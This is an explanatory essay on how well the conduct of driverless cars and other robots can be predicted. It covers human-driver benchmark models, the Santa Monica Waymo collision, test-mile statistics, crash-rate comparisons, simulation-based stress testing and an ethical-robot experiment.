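*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in real traffic it is often unclear when to start timing a driver's response. If an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, the hazard might begin when its wheels turn, when it touches the line or when it fails to steer back. In 2022 Johan Engström and colleagues proposed timing the response from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. They treat the response as the end of a gradual build-up of such evidence.

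A simulator study at the University of Leeds shows how much measured reaction time depends on when timing starts. An oncoming car steered into the driver's lane, and drivers generally braked or steered between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds after it began to turn. Those times are long by Green's figures, but for much of that period the other car could still have gone back to its own lane.

All these figures apply only to drivers who are looking at the road. For the 100-Car study, researchers at Virginia Tech filmed drivers for about a year. In almost 80% of the crashes, the driver had looked away just before the conflict began. A driver who is reading a message reacts when they look up, and the speed of the approaching car has little influence on when that happens.

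### Braking, swerving and doing nothing

The Leeds researchers varied the angle at which the oncoming car entered the lane but kept the time left before a collision the same. Each of the three versions had 21 or 22 drivers. When the car cut across steeply, most drivers avoided it by steering towards the opposite lane, which it had just left. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder and passed it on that side. At the angle in between, it headed straight for them, and most crashed. The researchers think drivers could not tell where the car would go at the middle angle, so neither side looked safe.

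In another simulator study, at Guelph in Canada, drivers approached a junction on a green light and a car from the right turned into their lane without giving way. Most drivers avoided the car if it had been waiting at the stop line, but many hit it if it came round the corner without stopping, although they reacted faster. About 10% of the drivers in this harder version crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted.

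Each of the 52 participants at Guelph faced three of these conflicts. Their response times and collision rates changed so much with repetition that Schumann and colleagues use only each participant's first attempt. People who have just had one emergency in a simulator expect another, so later trials poorly predict what they would do on a real road.

These studies count against the claim that people's behavior in an emergency can't be predicted at all. Someone who knows the angle of the oncoming car can predict which way most drivers will steer and, at the middle angle, that most will crash. It is much harder to predict whether a particular driver will brake before steering, or react half a second later than the previous driver. Nobody knows the angle before the emergency, so an engineer who wants to state in advance what a robot will do lacks that information too.

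The distribution of drivers' responses is well established for common conflicts, such as a car braking ahead, but less certain for rare ones. In a sample of 22 drivers, a measured share of 75% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### A driver who is always looking

To judge how well a car handled an emergency, a company needs a human benchmark, which is a measured or modelled human performance. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, built one called NIEON, for "non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard when it develops. Waymo's researchers set its response times using recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, in which people marked when the situation first became surprising and when the need to act was clear. The longer the situation takes to become clear, the later the modelled driver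 reacts.

In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed in simulation 16 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced the driver who had to respond to another road user's mistake, once with NIEON and once with Waymo's software. NIEON avoided 10 of the 16 crashes (62.5%) and the software avoided 12 (75%). They estimated that NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%.

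The software's lead is only two crashes, so one different outcome would have halved it. The real drivers avoided none of the crashes because the sample included only drivers who had crashed. In the same situations again, some would probably have reacted a little sooner and avoided the crash, without being any better at driving. This kind of study also leaves out crashes that the software might cause but a person would easily avoid. Crash rates per mile include those crashes but take far longer to collect.

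NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts. It is less informative about what the driver does next, even though the Leeds drivers' outcomes depended on which way they steered.

### The Waymo and TU Delft model

Schumann and colleagues, who work at Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), published a model of the whole manoeuvre in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Waymo (2026) calls it ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes.

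The model builds on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep their surprise low. In this theory, a creature expects the conditions that suit it, as a fish expects to be in water, and any departure from them counts as surprising. A driver expects to stay in the lane, keep moving and not hit anything, so an imminent crash is very surprising even to a driver who has watched it develop for several seconds.

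In the simulation, the driver perceives the other car only through the size and growth of its image. The program uses this to generate many possible paths for the other car, with a bias towards lawful ones, because people usually assume that others will keep to the rules. It then works out how bad the current plan would be if the other car took those paths. Collisions, leaving the lane, harsh braking and lost speed all make a plan worse. At every step the program updates a running total,

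*E(t + 1) = E(t) + λ × (badness of the current plan)*,

where *λ* sets how quickly the evidence builds up. Only when *E* reaches a threshold does the program search for a completely new plan. It examines a limited number of candidates, since people can't compare many in half a second, and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy. That quantity is lower for plans that lead to preferred outcomes, and also for plans that would reveal something useful, such as what lies behind a parked van.

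In one run, two cars are travelling at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence for a new plan, and 0.2 seconds to move the foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

The researchers tuned the model by hand to data on braking cars and to the Leeds results. In the Leeds scenarios, it steered to the same sides as people at the steep and shallow angles, and it crashed in 82.3% of runs at the middle angle. They then tested it on the Guelph junction without further tuning. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, and it usually avoided the car that had been waiting but often hit the one that had not stopped.

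The model did not fully match people's behavior. At the shallow angle, it typically steered at least half a second later than they did. Its response times also varied less, probably because every run used the same simulated driver, while the participants differed from one another. In the scenario where the car ahead braked, there was too little human data to check properly when people brake and when they swerve. All three scenarios involved only one other vehicle.

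Schumann and colleagues also changed parts of the model to see what each contributed. When they let it examine ten times as many plans, its crash rate at the middle angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. When they removed the gradual build-up of evidence, it reacted almost immediately and avoided every crash with the car that did not stop at the junction. But it did worse at the shallow angle, where it braked to a standstill and could no longer move out of the way. Some of the delay in human reactions may therefore be useful, because it gives the driver time to see where the other car is going.

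The researchers had tuned their model to other emergencies, but in the Guelph test it predicted fairly well what a group of Canadian drivers would do at a junction. It should have failed if people under stress were as unpredictable as the strongest form of the premise implies. Any company that compares its cars with a modelled human relies on this kind of predictability, so it can't also argue that nobody can predict what people will do in an emergency.

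### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes a company statement that she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it touched her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The statement did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON, and the journal did not accept the paper on the newer model until May.

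If these figures are right, the car hit the girl much less hard than the modelled human would have, since an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison depends heavily on the human's assumed response time. If both approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example of a car stopping for a pedestrian, the car needs about 3.6 metres of braking to slow to 6 mph, while the human reaches 14 mph after 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, the 2.3-metre difference takes 0.3 seconds to cover. A person who reacted 0.3 seconds sooner than the modelled human would have matched the car, and one who reacted 0.2 seconds later would have hit the girl without slowing down. Attentive drivers' reaction times easily differ by that much, so 14 mph is best treated as one point in a wide range.

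The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), in which it asks whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency also plans to look at whether the car kept to the posted speed limits, and a quick reaction would not settle either question.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March, draws on video from the car and from a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, but the collision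 happened only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car hit her near its right headlight, and she had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path.

The NTSB confirms the approach speed but gives no impact speed and has not yet determined a probable cause. The 6 and 14 mph figures still come only from Waymo. A later Reuters story about a separate investigation, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's inquiry into the collision but reports no outcome.

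### Which human to compare with

The table shows how the Santa Monica comparison changes if the human driver approaches more slowly. The last two rows are rough calculations that assume a one-second response time, the same braking as before and a child who appears at the same distance from the car.

| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, by the company's account | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
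| Waymo's modelled attentive human | 17 mph (assumed) | about 14 mph |
| Equally attentive human, slightly slower | 15 mph | about 8 mph |
| Equally attentive human, much slower | 10 mph | stops about 3 metres short |

A driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school at half past eight in the morning might well have slowed to 10 mph, and would then have done better than Waymo's car without reacting any faster than the modelled human. Careful drivers differ from merely attentive ones mainly in arriving more slowly. A benchmark that starts from the robot's own speed and position can test the robot's reactions, but it can't show that the robot should have been going slower to begin with.

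The average driver is a lower standard than either, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis would reduce injuries can sensibly use this benchmark, since robotaxis would replace those people's trips too. It is less suitable for judging whether a car handled one emergency acceptably, because we wouldn't excuse a taxi driver for hitting a child on the grounds that a driver who was texting would have hit her harder.

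Waymo describes the ReD model as "careful and competent", a phrase that British law also uses. But the model's parameters come from fitting it to ordinary participants in experiments. It leaves out their distraction but reproduces their limited planning and their trust that other drivers will obey the rules. At the middle angle in Leeds, the model crashes in about four runs out of five. That result is good for a description of people but lenient as a standard for machines, since a car that crashed just as often would meet it.

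Waymo also says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. This would be the right benchmark for Santa Monica, but the published tests do not cover such a case. Schumann and colleagues say further work is needed on, among other things, the perception of a pedestrian stepping into the street and road users hidden behind other objects.

Critics can fairly object that Waymo builds the model it uses to judge its own cars. Four of the paper's seven authors work for the company. But the paper was peer reviewed, much of the human data came from other researchers, and Waymo offers the code free for non-commercial research, so outsiders can check it for bias. Outsiders have less control over how Waymo uses the model. The company decides which collisions to publicise with a human comparison, and its Santa Monica statement gave the modelled impact speed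 but not the response time it was based on.

Regulators can write a benchmark themselves. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of how a competent and careful driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The model is much cruder than ReD and of no use for a child running out between parked cars, but anyone can check the calculation, and the company under assessment can't adjust the numbers after a crash. A regulator could write a similar model for school streets that fixes the approach speed as well as the response time.

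## What testing can show about a robot's conduct

Companies mostly predict how a driverless car will behave by driving it, on roads or in a simulator, and counting what goes wrong. The count is evidence of how often things go wrong, and simple mathematics shows how much evidence a given number of miles can provide.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a car has the same small probability *λ* of killing someone in every mile it drives, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is then

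*(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)*.

Now suppose the car has driven *n* miles and nobody has died. If *λ* were large, such a clean record would be very unlikely, so we can rule out every value of *λ* that would give it a chance below 5%. The largest value left satisfies *e^(−λn) = 0.05*. That makes *λn* equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so with 95% confidence

*λ < 3/n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works equally well for hours or deliveries. A delivery robot that has made 300 trips without an accident probably averages fewer than one accident per hundred trips, but its owner can't claim a much lower rate from those trips alone.

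*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h). Google's fleet, later Waymo's, drove 1.3 million miles by itself between 2009 and 2015.

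If one death occurs during the testing, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7, and the company needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

The formula also requires the test miles to resemble the miles the car will drive in service, and the car to stay the same throughout. Strictly speaking, if engineers change the software partway through, they have to start counting the miles again.

### Why a small improvement takes longer to show

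Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are somewhat better would take far more driving, because the number of deaths varies by chance.

Say that people would cause *m* deaths over the test distance and that the car is 20% safer, so we expect 0.8*m*. The actual count will typically differ from this by about √(0.8*m*). For 95% confidence, the gap of 0.2*m* has to be about 1.645 times that chance variation:

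*0.2m = 1.645 × √(0.8m)*, which gives *m* ≈ 54.

Human drivers cause about 54 deaths in 5 billion miles. A test of that length has only an even chance of showing that a safer car is safer, because about half the time the car will have slightly more deaths than expected. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising the chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles, or 518 years with a hundred cars. For a car that is only 5% safer, their figure is 215 billion miles. The 11-billion-mile test would also involve about 99 deaths, so the public would already be exposed to the risk during the test.

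Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so their rates can be measured in fewer miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95% confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than people's, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
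| The car is 20% better than people (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models rely on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 5-billion-mile result, since 43 deaths are enough for the approximation to work. But the approximation fails for large improvements. For a car 90% safer than people, the same formula gives 31 million miles, over which we would expect about 0.03 deaths. That can't be enough, since even a car with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than people. An exact calculation for small counts avoids this mistake, but testing would still take many miles because deaths are rare.

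### Software that must almost never fail

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center had made a similar argument in 1993 about software such as an airliner's flight controls. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would have to run one copy for 10 billion hours, or over a million years, to see it fail once. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

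Shared failures limit how reliable a system can be when it is built from less reliable parts, an approach engineers often suggest. In one such design, three teams write the program separately, all three versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But if 1% of each version's failures also occur in the others, for instance because all the teams misread the same sentence in the requirements, the system fails about once in a million hours, which is more than 30 times as often.

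In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently, and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would by chance. Butler and Finelli concluded that the argument from redundancy is circular, because testers could show that the versions rarely fail together only by measuring the same failure rate that is too low to measure.

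Safety is less demanding to test in road traffic than in aviation. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human driving at 25 mph results in about 3 deaths per 10 million hours. A large fleet could measure a rate that low within a few years, but only by driving among the public.

### How insurers counted Waymo's crashes

Waymo now has such a fleet. The most careful outside check on its crash rate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The paper is a preprint and may still change in peer review.

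Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers were hard to compare because the two groups report crashes differently. Companies had to tell the federal regulator, NHTSA, about almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. People mostly report larger crashes to the police, and they fail to report about half of all crashes. Comparing the two sets of records directly would make the self-driving cars look much worse than they are.

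Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports about automated cars from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents with a person driving, and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

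The crash rate for human drivers comes from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same urban areas where Waymo's driverless cars operated. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the years studied. Waymo supplied its own mileage. Its cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, while human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

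The obvious weakness of this comparison is that it relies on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. The reports list 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, and the researchers set aside 308 of them as too minor. If they had counted them all, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the incidents the researchers judged too minor. If we add that share of Waymo's minor crashes back in, its rate is about 2.3 per million, still some 44% below the human rate.

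The comparison could also be biased because more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while people did most of their driving elsewhere. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's share of miles there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.8 crashes per million miles, which hardly changes Waymo's advantage.

Differences between streets are harder to correct for. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, but nobody had mileage by speed limit to check this. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other places where the driverless cars did not go. Waymo's crash rate in the San Francisco area was only 35% lower than the human rate, and in Austin it had two crashes in about half a million miles, roughly the same rate as people.

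### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026 Waymo published results for more than 270 million miles of driving through the end of June. The company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than people would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed.

Waymo matches the two groups somewhat differently from the insurers. It compares its cars with passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties, and gives most weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes because people never report them, and corrects for this, but it makes no such correction for serious injuries.

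The choice of neighbourhoods makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the insurers' figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on dense city streets instead of drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is reasonable, because its cars drive on those dense streets, but a reader who sees only the percentage would not know how much it depends on which streets are used for comparison.

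Across all cities combined, though, the two methods agree closely on injuries. Teoh and colleagues find 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo finds 82%. Part of this reduction is unrelated to driving skill, because about half of the Waymo cars in the insurers' sample of crashes had nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injured people outside its cars, and that it finds a similar reduction in crashes where an airbag opens, which don't depend on who is aboard.

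The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. A reduction of 55 crashes, or 95%, implies that Waymo had about 3 where people would have had about 58. If Waymo was lucky, its true rate might correspond to almost 9 crashes, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. A more practical concern is that the count may rise later, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as unknown until it has one.

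Kalra and Paddock doubted in 2016 that test driving could determine how self-driving cars' injury rates compare with human drivers'. Waymo has since driven enough to determine this for its own cars in these cities, but it did so by carrying passengers through ordinary traffic for years. Because this evidence came after deployment, it doesn't show that engineers can establish a robot's conduct beforehand, which is the premise being tested.

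### Tesla's cars in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car who could intervene. The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA up to mid-January 2026. Tesla did not publish regular mileage figures, so Electrek estimated about 800,000 miles by extending a chart from the company's financial reports. That comes to about 17.5 crashes per million miles.

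This number is not comparable with the human figure of 4.06, because the 14 crashes are raw reports, like the 372 that the insurers began with for Waymo's driverless cars. If only one in six was serious enough for a reasonable person to report, as with Waymo, Tesla's rate would be about 3 per million, slightly below the insurers' figure of 3.48 for people in Austin. If all 14 were, it would be five times that figure. The true rate is probably between these, partly because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold just before Tesla began, which removed many trivial incidents from the data.

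Readers could normally settle this from the crash descriptions, but Tesla had asked the regulator to keep them confidential. The employees may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused by itself. None of the 14 crashes killed anyone, but that is almost no evidence of safety over such a short distance.

Most of Waymo's other competitors are equally hard to assess. American companies have to report their crashes but not how many miles they drive (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

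### What is known about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in crashes involving automated cars during their study period. In their data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are relatively safe. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence that the automated cars were safer.

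Since then Waymo cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a row of waiting vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the others. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died after another car ran over him and drove off, according to *Data*, a 2026 news report on the company's record in Phoenix.

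Neither case looks like a bad decision by the software. Both still belong in the count, because the human rate also includes crashes in which somebody else hit the driver. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure assumed no deaths. At the insurers' human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If Waymo really had only two, the result is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% standard. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone.

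### What a good crash rate leaves open

The crash rate is an average over the situations that the cars happened to meet. Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet hard cases, such as pedestrians who appear from behind parked vehicles, so its crash rate would be much higher if the cars handled these cases badly. That is convincing for hazards that turn up every day, but a flaw that matters once in 100 million miles would barely change the rate, even if it killed someone every time.

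Every car in the fleet may also share the flaw, so an unusual condition that affects a whole city can cause many cars to fail at once. The rate doesn't reflect this risk because it is calculated as if each mile were an independent trial.

A driverless car faces a different mix of situations in a new city. None of the five areas in Waymo's figures gets much snow, so the company's results don't apply to a winter in Minneapolis. The insurers caution that their findings may not hold in the next places Waymo operates, or for other companies.

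New software raises the same problem, even in the old cities. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious injuries per million miles, so by the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than people on this measure. The fleet can probably drive that in a few weeks. For fatal crashes, the new version would need about 136 million miles, half the total that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Waymo will normally have replaced the software before it has driven that far. A claim about the current version therefore depends on an argument that it is at least as good as the older ones.

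Some failures are not counted in crash rates because they don't cause crashes. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars deal with roadworks. *Data* found no crashes at freeway roadworks in Phoenix in the federal reports. Robotaxis that stall at a junction, or pass a school bus while children are getting off, may also cause no crash for months, so engineers have to look for such failures directly.

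### Tests built from scenarios

Engineers can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. In a scenario test, they describe a type of situation, such as a child stepping out between parked vans, and then vary its details. These might include the car's speed, the distance at which the child appears, the child's walking speed, the width of the gap and the light. Ten values for each of these five details give 100,000 versions, which is too many for a test track with a dummy but manageable in a simulator.

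Adding five more details with ten values each raises the number to 10 billion, so engineers can't test every version of even this one situation. They also have to think of a situation before they can test it. Many companies therefore take scenarios from recorded crashes. Waymo says that when its software replaced the drivers who caused the fatal crashes in Chandler in simulation, it avoided every crash. Like Waymo's other Chandler simulations, this one leaves out crashes that only the software would cause.

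### Searching for failures

A search program can choose the details itself and look for the ones that make the robot fail. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues presented a method called adaptive stress testing, which they tried on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It works roughly like this:

1. The testers define a failure. For ACAS X it was a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
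2. At each moment of a simulated flight, the search program chooses the disturbances, such as how the pilots steer.
3. The simulator runs the avoidance software against these choices and reports how close the aircraft came.
4. The program scores the run and uses the score to make better choices next time.

The score is

*log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … − penalty*,

where *p(xₜ)* is the probability of the disturbance at time *t*. The penalty applies only if no failure occurs, and it grows with the distance that remained between the aircraft. Unlikely disturbances lower the score, so a program that simply makes both pilots behave absurdly will do badly. The best-scoring run is the most probable way for the system to fail. The researchers did find near collisions in the prototype, and engineers could replay each one to see what had gone wrong.

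Researchers later applied the method to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. In 2019 Anthony Corso and colleagues pointed out that the search tended to find crashes no driver could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking straight into the car, and that it often found the same type of failure repeatedly. They changed the score to favour crashes in which the car had behaved improperly and that differed from those already found.

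Another variant searches for situations in which one system fails and a second does not. It is particularly useful for new software, because engineers can look for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not, without first driving 136 million miles.

A search for ways a robot can crash can't show how often any of them will happen, even if it finds twelve. If it finds none, a longer search might still find one.

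### Estimating the rate faster

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues combined the search for danger with an estimate of how often it occurs. A simulator that faithfully imitates ordinary driving spends nearly all its time on moments that carry no risk, so the researchers made the surrounding traffic more dangerous and then corrected the estimate for that change.

Researchers started with a model of how people normally drive, built from recordings. They then trained the simulated drivers around the test car to make hostile moves, such as cutting in sharply, when these were most likely to cause a crash. Training on ordinary traffic would have taken far too long, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

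The standard correction is called importance sampling. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters in real traffic, but in one of every 10 in the simulation. Each simulated crash that follows a cut-in therefore counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If the test car has 40 such crashes in 1,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate in real traffic is 40/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 4 crashes per million encounters.

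The researchers tested a real automated car this way on tracks in Michigan, while a computer simulated the hostile traffic and fed it to the car. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. This would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles to between 110,000 and 11 million, which a company could simulate or even drive before deployment.

The method gives reliable crash rates only if its model of ordinary traffic is accurate. It multiplies each crash by an estimate of how often its cause occurs, so if dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as the model assumes, the estimate for those crashes will be one-fifth of the true rate. If the model omits an event, such as a mattress falling off a truck, no correction can add the crashes it causes.

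### What a simulator leaves out

A simulated test can find only failures that the simulator can represent. Many simulators save time by skipping the cameras and giving the driving software information about its surroundings directly, such as that a pedestrian is four metres ahead. If a car tends to mistake a person in a carnival costume for a statue, tests in such a simulator won't reveal it.

Engineers often replay recordings from real streets to see what new software would have done, but the other road users in a recording can't react to the new software. If it brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind carries on as before and drives into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Engineers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that react, but the result then depends on how well they have modelled people.

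In 2025, Rachel Luo and colleagues proposed a way to measure and correct for the gap between simulator and road. Engineers run some of the same tests both in reality and in simulation, then use the paired results to adjust the results of many other simulated runs. With plenty of simulated runs, they need about *1 − ρ²* times as many real tests as they otherwise would, where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. That is about a fifth as many at a correlation of 0.9, but three quarters as many at 0.5.

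Apurva Badithela and colleagues tried a related method the same year on robot arms that handle objects, and reported that it reduced the number of tests on real hardware by more than 20 to 25%. That is useful, but far smaller than the reduction by factors of thousands that Feng and colleagues got by trusting their traffic model. Neither method helps with a failure that never appears in the simulator, because the simulated result is then always the same and gives no information about when the real failure will occur.

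Companies are also building simulators that learn from video instead of relying on programmers to describe each object. In February 2026 Waymo presented one that produces both camera images and readings from lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. It can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, so engineers can find a wider range of failures. Engineers need the simulator most for these rare situations, but they have few real recordings of them to compare it with. They therefore can't easily tell whether a car that handles a simulated elephant correctly would recognise a real one.

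Before each release, Waymo uses simulation, track tests and other evidence to judge whether the new software is safe enough. It describes its crash statistics as a check on that judgement after deployment. Engineers can quickly check a forecast about minor crashes and correct it within weeks if it is wrong, but they may not be able to check one about deaths until long after the company has replaced the software.

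## Proofs about what a robot will choose

Tests cover only the situations that someone has run, in traffic, on a track or in a simulator. A proof can cover every situation within stated limits, including those nobody thought to test. Michael Fisher, who wanted to prove the reasons for a robot's actions, has worked on such proofs for years with the computer scientist Louise Dennis. They studied the laboratory robot that hesitated because two other robots needed rescue at once. Researchers tested that robot physically and also used formal verification to check a version of its decision rules, so we can compare the two kinds of evidence on the same problem.

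### The robot that rescued other robots

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that sometimes puts itself at risk to keep someone else from harm. The researchers used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots made for teaching. One e-puck, named A after Isaac Asimov, carried the decision rules. Another, named H, stood in for a human. H drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles, but it could not detect the hole in its path. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The researchers gave A the hole's position, and a camera system gave it H's position and direction.

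The part of A's software that they call the consequence engine does a similar job to Arkin's ethical governor, since it can overrule what the robot would otherwise do. It relies on simulation, though. Every half second it went through these steps:

1. It took about 30 places to which A could move next.
2. For each one, it simulated the next ten seconds, including what H would do.
3. It scored the danger to A and to H in each simulated future.
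4. It picked a move by comparing the scores.

In the paper's simplified example of the scoring, the robot has only four possible moves. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
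| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move least dangerous for the human. In the table, that means moving ahead and to the right, even though the robot could stay safe by standing still. On the real e-puck, the researchers replaced the table with a smoother formula, a sum that favoured moves towards A's goal and, more strongly, moves towards any robot in danger.

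When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A drove into its path, H turned away to avoid a collision, and A went on to its goal. The researchers then added a second "human", H2, and placed H and H2 at the same distance from the hole. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that in 33 of these runs, A saved only one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

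### Why the same rules gave different outcomes

In all 33 runs, A had time to save one of the two and followed the same rules. The starting conditions varied slightly, because nobody can put three physical robots in exactly the same spots and start them at exactly the same instant. In some runs, A's simulation showed H in danger a moment before H2, so A set off towards H and reached it. Occasionally A did this quickly enough that it could still get to H2.

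In other runs, both robots appeared to be in danger at almost the same time, and A's scores for helping one or the other were so close that small movements could change which score was higher. Winfield (2025) explains that A could change its decision every half second, so it turned towards one robot, then the other, and lost the time it needed. A was not much faster than the robots it was chasing, travelling at most a metre in ten seconds while they travelled 70 centimetres.

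A rule to stay with the first robot until it was safe would probably have prevented most of this. Winfield and his colleagues decided against one, partly because they thought ethicists should choose it and partly because they wanted to see how a balanced dilemma would affect the robot.

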